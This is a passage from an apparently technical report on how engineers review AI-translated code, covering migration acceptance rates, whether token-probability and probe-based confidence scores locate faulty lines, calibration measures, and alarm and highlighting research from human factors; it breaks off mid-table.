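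Of the requests they decided on, teams merged 81% of the C++ changes and 33% of the Python ones. The central team had compiled every C++ project and run its unit tests before asking for a review. It could make only basic checks on the Python packages, whose remaining faults would appear when the owner deployed them. Engineers were therefore more willing to accept changes that came with better evidence, as they should be. But the C++ campaign also started earlier, its projects were more alike, and a part-time engineer helped with the reviews.

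Even the rejections are ambiguous. Teams rejected Python changes in 51 repositories (stores of a project's code), but later completed the migration themselves in 34 of them. In 14 of those 34, they reused most of the machine's changes. Some developers said they had closed the original request because they could not add their own corrections to it. The other 20 migrations are closer to disuse, although some of those teams may have had good technical reasons to start again. Over-acceptance is even harder to judge because Corchero and colleagues do not report how many merged changes later proved faulty.

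A developer can also reject a correct change because they wanted a different one. In 2024, M and colleagues observed eleven developers reviewing AI upgrades of code from an old version of Java to a newer one. The developers held the AI's code to the same standard as a teammate's, but they disagreed about what made a good upgrade. One wanted the smallest change that would build. Another wanted the code to use the new version's features, so a minimal upgrade would disappoint that developer even if it had no errors.

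Counts of edits have the same weakness. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out within Google's own code in a year. The model generated 74.45% of the 595 changes they submitted and made 69.46% of the edits. People made the rest, roughly 28,600 edits, but that figure does not separate repairs from work the model had never attempted. According to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), reviewers there treat such code like any other and add tests where the changed lines have none. Each added test counts as human work, although it may confirm that the model was right.

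### How the predictions fare

None of these studies tests whether reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Even the better translations in the IBM experiment had about one error for every four lines. Participants who left those errors in place had plenty of warning that the code was faulty, so the result may not apply well to a translator that gets 98 functions in 100 right.

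The evidence on time pressure complicates the prediction that hurried reviewers will mainly accept more errors. Everyone in the IBM experiment had the same 30 minutes, so it cannot show the effect of having less time. At Bloomberg, engineers with other priorities mostly postponed the decision, which kept out both right and wrong changes. At the company that doubled its output, by contrast, more changes went through with no human review. The difference may depend on who wanted the change, since a team has more reason to hurry its own new feature than a migration that someone else proposed. An experiment that forces a verdict would not measure how often reviewers postpone.

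In the IBM experiment, one participant said that a simple bug in a line for joining file paths "nearly destroyed my confidence in the tool". This loss of trust fits the prediction that an early, obvious error does lasting damage, but nobody checked whether the participant went on to reject more correct lines.

People who had used Python recently improved the code more often, which agrees with part of the prediction about fluent engineers. But the researchers did not separate errors visible in the Python alone from errors that show only when it is compared with the Java, and they did not count correct lines that people rewrote. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, experienced programmers rated themselves above the tool and less experienced ones rated the tool above themselves, which gives some support to the reasoning behind the prediction. The two groups still described much the same checks,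 so greater confidence in one's own skill did not lead to noticeably different reviewing.

The 2021 interviews offer only weak evidence for the prediction that people will ignore highlighting that is often wrong. Six of eleven engineers began to doubt the highlights within minutes, partly because so many fell on punctuation and comments. A later study measured how well TransCoder's scores tracked its errors, which determines whether the engineers were right to doubt the highlights.

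## Whether a line's confidence score shows that the line is wrong

The IBM prototype marked in red the tokens to which TransCoder had given a low probability, but a reviewer wants to know where the code is wrong. To decide how carefully to read a line, the reviewer also needs to know how much harm an error there would do. A confidence score could express any of these three things, and a line can rank high on one and low on another.

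### Predictability, error and harm

Confidence highlighting falsely marks new variable names for the same reason that it falsely marks comments. If the Python translation needs a variable that the Java code did not have, the model may split its probability among `i`, `index` and `pos`, although any of them would work.

A translation model can assign high confidence to a harmful error. *RulER* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TransCoder. The Java expression `N.substring(i, l1 + i)` takes the characters from position `i` up to but not including position `l1 + i`. TransCoder translated it into C++ as `N.substr(i, l1 + i)`, where the second argument is a length. If `N` is "1212" and `i` and `l1` are both 1, the Java returns "2" and the C++ returns "21". The paper does not report the probabilities, but translation models tend to assign high probability to near-copies of the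 source.

An early mistake can also make a later one more predictable, because the model conditions each token on the code it has already written. *Guided Debugging of Auto-Translated Code Using Differential Testing* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python program that puts a `#` between all the letters of a string and later removes the `#` characters by keeping every second character. GPT-3.5's C++ translation put a `#` only at each end of the string, and then kept every character. A developer who noticed both differences did not suspect an error, because the second change seemed logical given the first.

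The harm an error would do is also separate from the chance that a line is wrong. In the payment routine, where an error loses 6,000 minutes, a line with a 0.5% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 30 minutes. A log message with a 5% chance of a two-minute error has an expected loss of 0.1 minutes, so the payment line needs far more care even though it is less likely to be wrong. None of the scores below includes harm, although a display could combine it with the chance of error.

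### Two ways to score a line

A model gives probabilities to tokens, so a tool that marks whole lines has to combine them. Agarwal, Talamadupula and colleagues (2020), in *Quality Estimation & Interpretability for Code Translation*, used two formulas. For a line whose tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they are

joint uncertainty = 1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

minimum-based uncertainty = 1 − the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ.

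The two can disagree about which line is more doubtful:

| Line | Joint uncertainty | Minimum-based uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve tokens, each at 0.97 | .31 | .03 |
| Four tokens, three at 0.99 and one at 0.80 | .22 | .20 |

A tool that can highlight only one line would highlight the long line if it used the joint formula and the short line if it used the minimum-based score. The joint formula is a product, so it makes long lines look more uncertain, just as it does with long functions. The minimum-based score ignores length, but a single unusual name can determine it.

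Averaging the probabilities would avoid both problems but create a worse one, because one wrong token can break a program and an average over many tokens hides it, as *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) points out. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, found support for this when they had 14 models repair or improve existing code. On ordinary bug repairs, the scores of correct and incorrect repairs lay 0.13 to 0.26 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 when they used the smallest token probability, but only 0.01 to 0.03 apart for most models when they averaged over the whole repair.

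The smallest probability did less well when the model was responding to a human reviewer's comment, where whole-output scores were better at ranking correct revisions above incorrect ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that such comments allow several correct answers, so a low probability often means that the model was choosing between good options. If they are right, a low probability should be a better sign of error in a literal translation, where each line has few correct forms, than in an idiomatic one.

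### What TransCoder's scores tracked

Agarwal and colleagues drew on the interviews with eleven engineers and then tested whether TransCoder's uncertainty matched problems that programmers would recognise. They translated 400 Java programs into Python and checked the results with Pylint, which reports likely mistakes and style violations without running the code. For each of 20 common warnings, they calculated the correlation between a line's uncertainty and whether the line triggered the warning.

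The highest correlation was 0.112, for the use of an undefined variable, a fault that appeared in 218 of the 400 translations. The other correlations were lower, with the lowest slightly below zero, and the two line scores gave almost the same results. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that there was no significant correlation.

The scores may have been more useful than the low correlation suggests, because a correlation with a rare event is small even when the score is informative. If 1% of lines used an undefined variable, a correlation of 0.112 would mean that their average uncertainty was about 1.1 standard deviations above that of other lines, a useful difference. If 10% did, the difference would be only 0.4 standard deviations. The paper gives the number of translations with each warning but not the share of lines, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

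Pylint warnings are also a poor proxy for translation errors. Many concern naming or line length, which do not affect behaviour. Pylint would not flag `high = size` in the bank's `find` function, because `size` exists and the assignment is legal. The test therefore doesn't show whether TransCoder's scores could find faulty logic. The scores were discouraging in one program that Agarwal and colleagues examined closely. The Java had both a variable called `max` and the function `Math.max`, and TransCoder merged them, so the Python tried to call a number as if it were a function. TransCoder gave one of these faulty calls a low confidence score and another a high one.

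Other studies of raw probabilities have had mixed results. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites a code-completion study in which tokens with high uncertainty were much more likely to be wrong. Completion studies may make such scores look better at finding errors than they are, since researchers often count a token as right only if it matches the original text, so an unexpected but equivalent name counts as an error.

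### How to tell whether a score is calibrated

A score can rank lines usefully even when its values are misleading. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, its predictions with confidence p are correct with frequency p. Researchers check calibration with several measures.

Suppose a translation has 100 lines, ten of them wrong, and three tools estimate the chance that each line is wrong. The first tool gives every line 10%. The second gives 20 lines 40% and the other 80 lines 2.5%. Eight of the 20 lines and two of the 80 are wrong, so its estimates match the actual error rates exactly. The third tool gives the same 20 lines 90% and the rest 30%.

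The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a wrong line and 0 for a right one. If rᵢ is the estimate for line i, oᵢ the outcome and N the number of lines, then

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (rᵢ − oᵢ)².

A lower score is better, but a tool can get a low one simply because errors are rare. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the tool with one that gives every line the overall error rate b, whose Brier score is b × (1 − b):

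skill score = 1 − Brier score / (b × (1 − b)).

A perfect tool has a skill score of 1, a tool that gives every line the overall rate has a score of 0, and a tool that does worse than that has a negative score.

Expected calibration error groups the lines into bins by their estimates. It is the average gap between a bin's average estimate and its share of wrong lines, with each bin weighted by its number of lines. A fourth measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong line has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. It does not measure calibration.

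| Tool | Brier score | Skill score | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every line | .090 | 0 | 0 | .50 |
| 40% or 2.5% | .068 | .25 | 0 | .83 |
| 90% or 30% | .178 | −.98 | .32 | .83 |

The tool that gives every line 10% has no calibration error, but its scores don't help a reviewer decide where to look. A low calibration error is therefore of little use without a positive skill score. The tool that gives each line either 90% or 30% ranks the lines as well as the calibrated tool does, but a reviewer who believed its numbers would greatly overestimate the chance that a line is wrong.

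Such a tool is easy to repair. Platt scaling uses examples with known outcomes to fit a two-parameter curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Here it could turn 90% into 40% and 30% into 2.5%. It cannot fix the tool that gives every line the same estimate, because rescaling does not separate lines that have the same score.

### Better ways to score a line

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, compared four ways of estimating whether a line of AI-written code needs changing. They gave 1,775 programming problems to GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-Coder, a smaller open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested the answers. The problems asked for new functions, not translations. Both models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

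Gros and Devanbu decided which lines were wrong by looking for the smallest repair to each faulty program. They gave two stronger models the failing tests and, where one existed, a correct solution. From the repairs that passed every test, they chose the one that changed the fewest lines. If neither model succeeded, they compared the program with the correct solution, or left the problem out when there was none. A line counted as wrong if the repair edited it or inserted something between its tokens. This rule covers omissions, so `high = size` would count as wrong if the repair changed it to `high = size - 1`.

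The simplest of the four methods scores a line by its smallest token probability. Self-assessment prompts the model to reread its code and give a confidence score for every line.

Repeated sampling generates five more answers to the same problem, with some randomness, and checks which tokens of the original reappear in each. A token that reappears in three of the five has a confidence of 60%, and the line's confidence is the average over its tokens. The method misses errors that the model makes every time. If each new translation of `find` had a 90% chance of omitting `- 1`, all five would omit it 59% of the time. Even a correct translation might not lower the line's confidence, because `high = size - 1` still contains every token of `high = size`, and the description of the method mentions no penalty for insertions.

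A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token. Gros and Devanbu trained one to recognise which states went with lines that needed repair. The states can come from a different model than the one that wrote the code. GPT-4o's internal states are not public, so they fed its finished code to Qwen models with 0.5 billion or 7 billion parameters and probed those.

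The table gives skill scores for lines after Platt scaling. In the last column, the problems came from popular GitHub projects, and the probes were trained only on the other three collections.

| Method | GPT-4o, all problems | Qwen, all problems | GPT-4o, GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | .03 | .01 | .04 |
| Repeated sampling | .13 | .13 | .19 |
| Self-assessment | .17 | .10 | .03 |
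| Probe of the 0.5-billion model | .19 | .31 | .08 |
| Probe of the 7-billion model | .22 | .33 | .05 |

Token probability, the basis of TransCoder's red marks, was hardly a better guide to errors than the overall error rate. Before rescaling, it was worse than the error rate, with skill scores of −0.34 for GPT-4o and −1.18 for Qwen. The probes did best on problems like those they had been trained on, but lost most of their advantage on unfamiliar code. Gros and Devanbu suggest that repeated sampling did well on the GitHub projects because models train on GitHub code, so variation between samples reflects what they learned from it.

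The accuracy of GPT-4o's self-assessment depended heavily on the kind of code. On short, well-known exercises, its stated confidence had a skill score of 0.36 and an AUC of 0.94. On the GitHub projects, its unscaled estimates had a calibration error of 0.49, meaning they were off by 49 percentage points on average. A company that tested such a score on textbook exercises would badly misjudge how the score performs on the company's own systems. To rescale it, the company would need a sample of its own translations in which someone had already found the errors.

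### Knowing that a program is wrong and knowing where

Much of the probes' skill score of about 0.2 could come from recognising failed programs, which is easier than finding the faulty lines within them. About 60% of the GPT-4o programs that Gros and Devanbu used had passed their tests, so every line in them counted as right. The failed programs often needed extensive changes, and the average model-written repair replaced 39% of the tokens. A method that gave every line in a failed program the same high risk would therefore appear skilful, even though it could not distinguish the faulty lines from the others in that program.

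Someone who knew only which GPT-4o programs had failed, and gave every token in them the same risk, would get a skill score for tokens of a little over 0.2, according to a rough calculation from the paper's averages. The probes scored lower, at 0.14 and 0.17.

Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used probes to judge whole programs and individual lines separately. In the best setting, a probe judging whole programs had an AUC of 0.90. Predicting wrong lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs was much harder. When the probe ranked lines in incorrect programs only, the faulty line was among the top three 81% of the time in the best setting. Three lines chosen at random from a twelve-line function with one faulty line would include that line 25% of the time.

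This ranking is useful when a test has already failed. An engineer who sees `find` halt on 30 knows that something is wrong and could start with the three lines that rank highest. When every test passes, the engineer does not know whether there is a fault, but the ranking still puts three lines at the top.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States*, also start from an answer already known to be wrong. Their system learns general patterns in a model's internal states from large amounts of unlabelled code, then needs only about a hundred programs with marked errors to train a classifier. The marked errors were all in Python, but Huang and colleagues report that the classifier also worked on Java and on other tasks, including translation. The method would suit a company with plenty of old code and few records of which translated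 lines were faulty.

Confidence scores can be much lower on average for wrong tokens than for correct ones and still be poor at picking out errors. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) planted errors in programs and tested models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. One model's confidence was 0.58 higher on average for correct tokens than for planted errors. Yet the token with the lowest confidence was an error only 9.4% of the time, because a few correct tokens scored even lower than the errors.

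A designer could easily remove some false marks by leaving comments out of the confidence score. *Code Is More Than Text* measured uncertainty separately for comments and code and tested how well each predicted failed programs. Uncertainty about the code had an AUC of 0.716, while uncertainty about the comments had an AUC of 0.375, which is worse than guessing. The engineers who were puzzled by red marks on comments therefore had good reason to be.

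All these methods would be less useful to a reviewer if errors were rare. By the paper's averages, almost 30% of the tokens in GPT-4o's programs needed changing, but a good translator might get only ten lines in 1,000 wrong. Marking a tenth of those lines at random would catch about one of the ten errors. Suppose instead that a tool marks 10% of the correct lines, and that its scores for correct and wrong lines form bell curves of equal width. With the AUC of 0.61 that Gros and Devanbu found for token probability, it would mark about two of the ten wrong lines along with 99 correct ones. With the smaller probe's AUC of 0.76, it would mark about four of the wrong lines and the same number of correct ones as before.

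### Using the source code as a check

Most of these methods try to infer from a written request what the programmer wanted. A translator also has the source program, which shows what the target program should do on any input that both can run. Several tools from 2025 find wrong lines by comparing the two programs' behaviour, without relying on the model's confidence.

Wu and colleagues' tool generates many inputs and runs the source and the translation on each. It gives a line of the translation a higher score if runs that pass through it often produce output that differs from the source's. It also adds some weight for loops and conditions, which developers had said were prone to error. In 211 translations from Python to C++ by GPT-3.5, the tool left developers with an average of 29% of the lines to inspect.

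That figure does not show how often the faulty line was among the 29%. Two of the researchers rated the suggestions, which averaged 3.18 on a scale where 3 means the marked lines are closely related to the error and 5 means they contain it. The `find` function shows how the tool could mark a nearby line. Every run executes the faulty line, `high = size`, including the many runs that give the right answer. When the target is larger than everything on the list, the run also executes `low = mid + 1`, a correct line that runs for smaller targets often skip. The correct line would therefore look more suspicious than the faulty one.

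*RulER* first matches each source statement with its translation, using rules learned from correct translations. To learn a rule, the tool deletes one statement from a program, has a language model translate the program again, and records which target statement has disappeared. *RulER* then runs the source and the translation on an input for which their outputs differ, and stops where they first follow different paths or a variable has different values. On `find` with the target 30, `high` is 3 in the Java and 4 in the Python, so the comparison would stop at the third line.

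Jin and colleagues tested this on 553 faulty translations from Java or Python to C++. *RulER* found a line responsible for the error in 77.6% of them. Of the two earlier tools, TransMap found one in about 65% and BatFix in about 47%. *RulER* located 81% of TransCoder's errors and 65% of those made by the newer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, though the latter figure is based on only 107 translations.

These results are not directly comparable with the probes' skill scores, because *RulER* starts from a translation that has already failed a test. The `find` example suggests that a tool could sometimes detect an error without a failed test. When the target is 8, both versions return position 1, yet `high` still starts at 3 in one and 4 in the other. *Enhancing LLMs in Long Code Translation through Instrumentation and Program State Alignment* (2025) describes a method that would detect this difference. It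 inserts matching breakpoints in the two programs and accepts the translation only if both the intermediate values and the outputs agree.

Checking intermediate values will also flag some correct lines. Jin and colleagues describe a Python program that adds ones to an empty list. The C++ version reserves an array of the final size and then fills it with ones. The results are the same, but the array starts with whatever was in memory, so *RulER* marked the line that creates it. Table positions start at one in COBOL and at zero in Java, so a correct translation of a COBOL search would give `high` a different starting value, and a simple comparison would mark the line that sets it.

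## What reviewers infer from marked and unmarked lines

Highlighting shows a reviewer which lines are marked, but not the scores behind them. It therefore works like an alarm and can be wrong in the same two ways. In the bank's `find` function, a mark on the correct `//` is a false alarm, and the unmarked error in `high = size` is a miss.

Joachim Meyer (2001, 2004) distinguished two responses to an alarm. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) defines compliance as what a person does when the alarm reports a problem, and reliance as what the person does when it reports none. In code review, compliance means checking or changing a highlighted line, and reliance means treating the absence of a mark as a sign that a line needs no check. A reviewer can comply without relying by checking every highlighted line and then reading the rest as carefully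 as they would without highlighting.

Colour doesn't show what might be wrong with a line, so the reviewer has to guess. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) found in *Must AI Spell It Out?* that people monitoring simulated drones could usually work out the rest of a shortened alert, such as "battery low", from an earlier briefing. The IBM engineers had no such briefing about the red marks, and many guessed wrongly how the translator worked.

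### What a mark and its absence should tell a reviewer

Suppose a translation has 1,000 lines, ten of them wrong, and three tools each mark 99 of the 990 correct lines. The tools differ only in how many of the ten errors they mark. The first tool is about as good as marking lines by token probability would be.

| Errors marked | Chance that a marked line is wrong | Chance that an unmarked line is wrong |
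|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 2.0% | 0.89% |
| 4 of 10 | 3.9% | 0.67% |
| 6 of 10 | 5.7% | 0.45% |

In the earlier example, where an error that ships takes 120 minutes to deal with, a half-minute check was worth making if the chance of an error was above 0.7%. Every marked line is above that threshold, although most marked lines contain no error. With the first tool, the unmarked lines are above it too, so a reviewer who skips them is misusing the highlighting. With the third tool, the unmarked lines are not above it, so skipping them is reasonable even though four errors will ship. In the payment routine, every line is worth checking whichever tool the bank uses.

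More false marks should make reviewers less willing to act on a mark, but should hardly affect how they treat unmarked lines. If the third tool marked 297 correct lines instead of 99, the chance that a marked line is wrong would fall from 5.7% to 2.0%, while the chance for an unmarked line would rise only from 0.45% to 0.57%. Missed errors are the reason to distrust unmarked lines, so on Meyer's account false alarms reduce compliance (acting on marks) and misses reduce reliance (trusting unmarked lines).

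### Whether people keep the two responses apart

Dixon and colleagues tested this on 32 students, who used a joystick to hold a moving target in place while watching a gauge. The gauge's safe range changed every 30 seconds, so the students had to do mental arithmetic to tell whether the gauge had left it. This failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. A quarter of the students had no aid, and the others heard a voice when a computer detected a failure. One version of this aid made no errors. Another announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, and a third raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students with a faulty aid knew which kind of error to expect.

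| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to respond to a failure the aid announced | 0.91 (same trials, no announcement) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid, but they steered worse, presumably because they were also watching the gauge. Misses therefore reduced their reliance on the aid but not their compliance with its alerts. False alarms reduced both. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long as the perfect-aid group to respond to a real failure. They also steered worse when there was no alert, although their aid never missed a failure and they could have ignored the gauge until an alert came. They were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

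Dixon and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance are not fully independent. The effect on reliance is harder to interpret than the effect on compliance, because the aid that gave false alarms stayed silent throughout only eight of the 80 trials. The researchers suggest that students may have looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster. In that case, the students were preparing for a false alarm and may not have doubted the silence. The researchers also suggest that false alarms lower trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses.

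If the second explanation is right, the imbalance should shrink when both kinds of error are obvious. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a study in which easily noticed misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust. In code review, the two kinds of error are rarely equally obvious. An engineer can dismiss a mark on a bracket in a second, but may not learn for years that an unmarked line was wrong. In Dixon's study, a green or red flash after every trial showed the students whether their response had been right.

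Reviewers are therefore likely to lose trust in the marks quickly, as six of the eleven IBM engineers did, but to get few reasons to doubt the unmarked lines. Their behaviour then matters more than their opinion of the tool. Reviewers who ignore the marks and read everything gain nothing from them but are no worse off than without them. Highlighting is dangerous when it marks few of the errors and reviewers still skip the unmarked lines.

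### Marks that show how likely an error is

A graded alarm has more than two levels, so it can separate a probable fault from a possible one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms in 1988, calling them "likelihood alarm displays". Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, and a simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that these displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their attentional load.

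Grading the marks is most useful when a reviewer doesn't have time to check them all. Suppose the tool that marks six of the ten errors colours ten of its 105 marked lines red, four of which are wrong, and the other 95 yellow, two of which are wrong. A reviewer with time for 20 checks would find about one error by choosing marked lines at random, and about four by starting with the red ones. Grading doesn't help the reviewer find the other four of the ten errors, which are on unmarked lines.

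Grading the marks may not make it safe to mark many more lines, even if reviewers treat the weakest ones lightly, because dismissing a faint mark still takes some attention. In experiments on cockpit displays of nearby air traffic, Colcombe found that aids with more false alarms made people worse at tracking and memory tasks they were doing at the same time, and that likelihood alerts did not offset the harm from a lower alarm threshold.

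People adjust their answers to a stated likelihood. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether there was an enemy target. An aid then displayed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that a target was present, and these figures matched how often targets appeared. When the images were clear, the students reported a target in about 34%, 52% and 77% of cases respectively.

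They also made more false reports when the aid was more confident. Among clear images without a target, they reported one in 26% of cases when the aid gave a 25% chance of a target and in 63% when it gave a 75% chance, compared with 36% when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss liken this to automation bias. But some of the increase is sensible, because a person who knows that three in four images contain a target should report one on weaker evidence. In a code review, a strong mark would lead even a sensible reviewer to reject more correct lines.

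### Pilots who saw how confident their aid was

The closest parallel from the cockpit is an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence in its current judgement. According to Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, the overall reliability was 70%, and the updated display also showed the aid's confidence on the previous four occasions.

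Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. Price adds that pilots who knew only the aid's overall accuracy made twice as many errors on the main task and were more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, especially when they were busy.

Both groups had an aid, so the comparison isolates the effect of providing confidence information for each decision. This is similar to telling one reviewer that 99% of the translated lines are right and showing another which lines are doubtful.

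The benefit might not carry over to code. The pilots saw one confidence level for one piece of advice, so they never had to decide what the absence of a mark meant. They could soon tell when a response to the ice had failed, whereas an engineer who accepts `high = size` may see nothing wrong. The aid was also unreliable enough to keep them wary. McGuirl and Sarter defined its confidence as an accurate prediction of its own accuracy, and most scores for lines of code are much less accurate. The experiment is good evidence that busy professionals can use an accurate confidence display, but it doesn't show how carefully they would read the parts of a text that a display left unmarked.

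The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure that happened once per session, and all of them missed it. McGuirl and Sarter concluded from this that the confidence display did not demand extra attention. Price rightly objects that because everyone in both groups missed the failure, the result cannot show whether the display made the task harder.

Later results are less encouraging. Price tested ways of showing confidence, including numbers, bars, colours and faces, on people choosing a prescription drug plan with a computer's advice. None improved their decisions or changed their trust compared with showing no confidence. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found that confidence information did not help people decide when to follow advice on managing uncrewed vehicles. It notes that participants had a second task in the studies where graded alarms helped,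 and suggests that people depend more on confidence information when they have less time to verify advice. If so, marks should affect reviewers with a long queue more than those with time to spare, and the hurried reviewers are also more likely to skip unmarked lines.

### When marks help reviewers catch more errors

Let r be the share of errors that the tool marks. Reviewers catch a share m of the marked errors and a share u of the unmarked ones, and without any marks they would catch a share b of all errors. Marks help when

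rm + (1 − r)u > b.

The same condition can also be written as

r(m − b) > (1 − r)(b − u).

The left side is what reviewers gain on marked errors and the right side is what they lose on unmarked ones. The table shows how far u can fall before the loss cancels the gain, if reviewers catch 80% of marked errors. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Share of errors marked (r) | Lowest u if b = .5 | Lowest u if b = .7 |
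|---|---|---|
| .6 | .05 | .55 |
| .3 | .37 | .66 |
| .1 | .47 | .69 |

If a tool marks 60% of the errors, reviewers who used to catch half of them could almost stop reading the unmarked lines and still catch as many as before. If it marks 30%, they break even when their detection rate on unmarked lines falls from 50% to 37%. The last row describes marks on a random tenth of the lines, which would cover a tenth of the errors on average. In that case, reviewers who pay even slightly less attention to the unmarked lines catch fewer errors than before.

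Random marks could still appear to work. If reviewers examined the marked tenth more closely and read the rest as usual, they would catch 53% of the errors instead of 50%, but only because they had spent more time. A control group with the same time limit would reveal this.

Good reviewers have less to gain from marks and can relax less before they lose that gain, as the last column shows. A mammography study fits this pattern. Computer marks on the images improved the performance of less able readers and worsened that of more able ones (cited in Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*).

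Their own experiments show how u can fall. In the first, 30 people searched photographs of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars, for a single small defect. Before each photograph, a simulated AI announced whether it had found a defect. In half of these trials, a red box also marked the supposed location. Of every 60 defects, the AI found and correctly located 42, put the box in the wrong place for nine and missed nine.

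Overall, the boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% and saved about a third of a second per photograph. But when the box was in the wrong place, people were more likely to overlook the real fault than when the same photograph had no box. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the fault less often. People differed widely in how they searched.

The boxes located 70% of the faults, which helps explain why they did more good than harm overall. A tool that marked fewer of the errors would provide less benefit to offset the same neglect of unmarked lines. Chocolate is also easier to inspect than code, because any irregularity counts as a fault and no mould contained more than one. An engineer who finds that a marked line is correct may be tempted to conclude, without good reason, that the whole function is correct.

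Making marks more conspicuous may not solve this. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment on medical images in which a full circle around a suspected tumour helped people find tumours inside it more than a dashed circle did, but made them worse at finding tumours outside it. A designer who tries to raise m may therefore lower u.

False marks lower m, the share of marked errors that reviewers catch, rather than u, the share of unmarked errors they catch. Suppose false marks lead a reviewer to treat half of the marked errors like any other line, and the reviewer catches 50% of those and 80% of the rest. Then m drops from .80 to .65. If the tool marks 60% of the errors, the marks do harm once u falls below about .28. With m at .80, they would do harm only if u fell below .05.

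Measuring the loss on unmarked lines also requires knowing how hard the unmarked errors are to spot. Confidence scores tend to miss errors that look plausible, and reviewers may miss them too. A low u could therefore mean that the errors were subtle, not that the marks drew attention away from them. Müller and colleagues controlled for this by showing each photograph with a box to some participants and without one to others. A code review study could do the same with a control group that sees no highlights.

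### The time that false marks take

Catching more errors is not enough if finding them takes too long. If a translation contains E errors, each costing L minutes when it ships, and marks add T minutes to the review, they are worth having when

E × (rm + (1 − r)u − b) × L > T.

Suppose a tool marks three of the ten errors in the 1,000-line translation, along with 99 correct lines. Checking every mark for half a minute takes 51 minutes, nearly all of it spent on correct code. If reviewers catch 80% of the marked errors and 40% of the others, they find 5.2 errors on average, compared with 5 without marks. If each error caught saves 120 minutes, the extra 0.2 saves 24 minutes, so checking the marks takes more time than it saves unless reviewers also spend less time on the unmarked lines. In the payment routine, where each error caught saves 6,000 minutes, the same improvement saves 1,200 minutes,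 far more than the checks take.

T is negative when marks shorten the review, as they will for anyone who skims the unmarked lines. Suppose a reviewer finishes 90 minutes sooner but misses half an error more on average. This saves a net 30 minutes on the ordinary code but loses a net 2,910 minutes on the payment routine.

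## Experiments with highlighted code and text

Whether marks do more good than harm depends on how many errors reviewers catch on marked and unmarked lines, which only experiments can measure. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, measured how programmers correct marked code. An AI had written the code from an English description, so the programmers had no source program to compare it with.

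### Two kinds of mark on the same code

The 30 participants worked for one large American technology company and had some experience of Python, though 16 had never used an AI tool that completes code. They corrected three short programs each, with ten minutes per program. The researchers chose programs with errors from the output of Codex, a long-outdated OpenAI model. Participants could run the code and a set of unit tests as often as they liked.

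Each participant worked on the same three programs, one with no marks, one with probability marks and one with edit-model marks, assigned at random. Probability marks covered tokens with a generation probability below 0.694, much like the red tokens in the IBM prototype. For the edit-model marks, nine other programmers had corrected the programs beforehand, six per program, and the tool marked each token that at least four of the six had changed or deleted. The two kinds of mark covered almost the same amount of code, 205 and 203 characters in total.

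The edit-model marks were therefore based on corrections to the same code that participants were about to correct. No tool could use such corrections for new code, so the experiment shows what near-ideal marks could achieve, and Vasconcelos and colleagues call it a best case.

The two kinds of mark fell in different places. One program was supposed to check whether a number has any prime factors besides 2, 3 and 5, but Codex had written much of it in Ruby, the wrong language, so fixing it was a little like translating it by hand. The edit-model marks covered the Ruby keywords and a block of unnecessary code. The probability marks missed the most obvious errors and covered `def`, which was correct.

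Another program converted numbers to base 7 but added a 0 to the end of every answer, so 10 would come out as "130" instead of "13". The edit-model marks covered only that 0, while the probability marks covered correct words such as `if` and `return`. The last program looked for the most common word in a text. The edit-model marks covered exactly its two errors, and the probability marks covered one of them, along with a comment and some correct code.

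### What the marks changed

In the table, a token survives if the participant neither changes nor removes it.

| | No marks | Probability marks | Edit-model marks |
|---|---|---|---|
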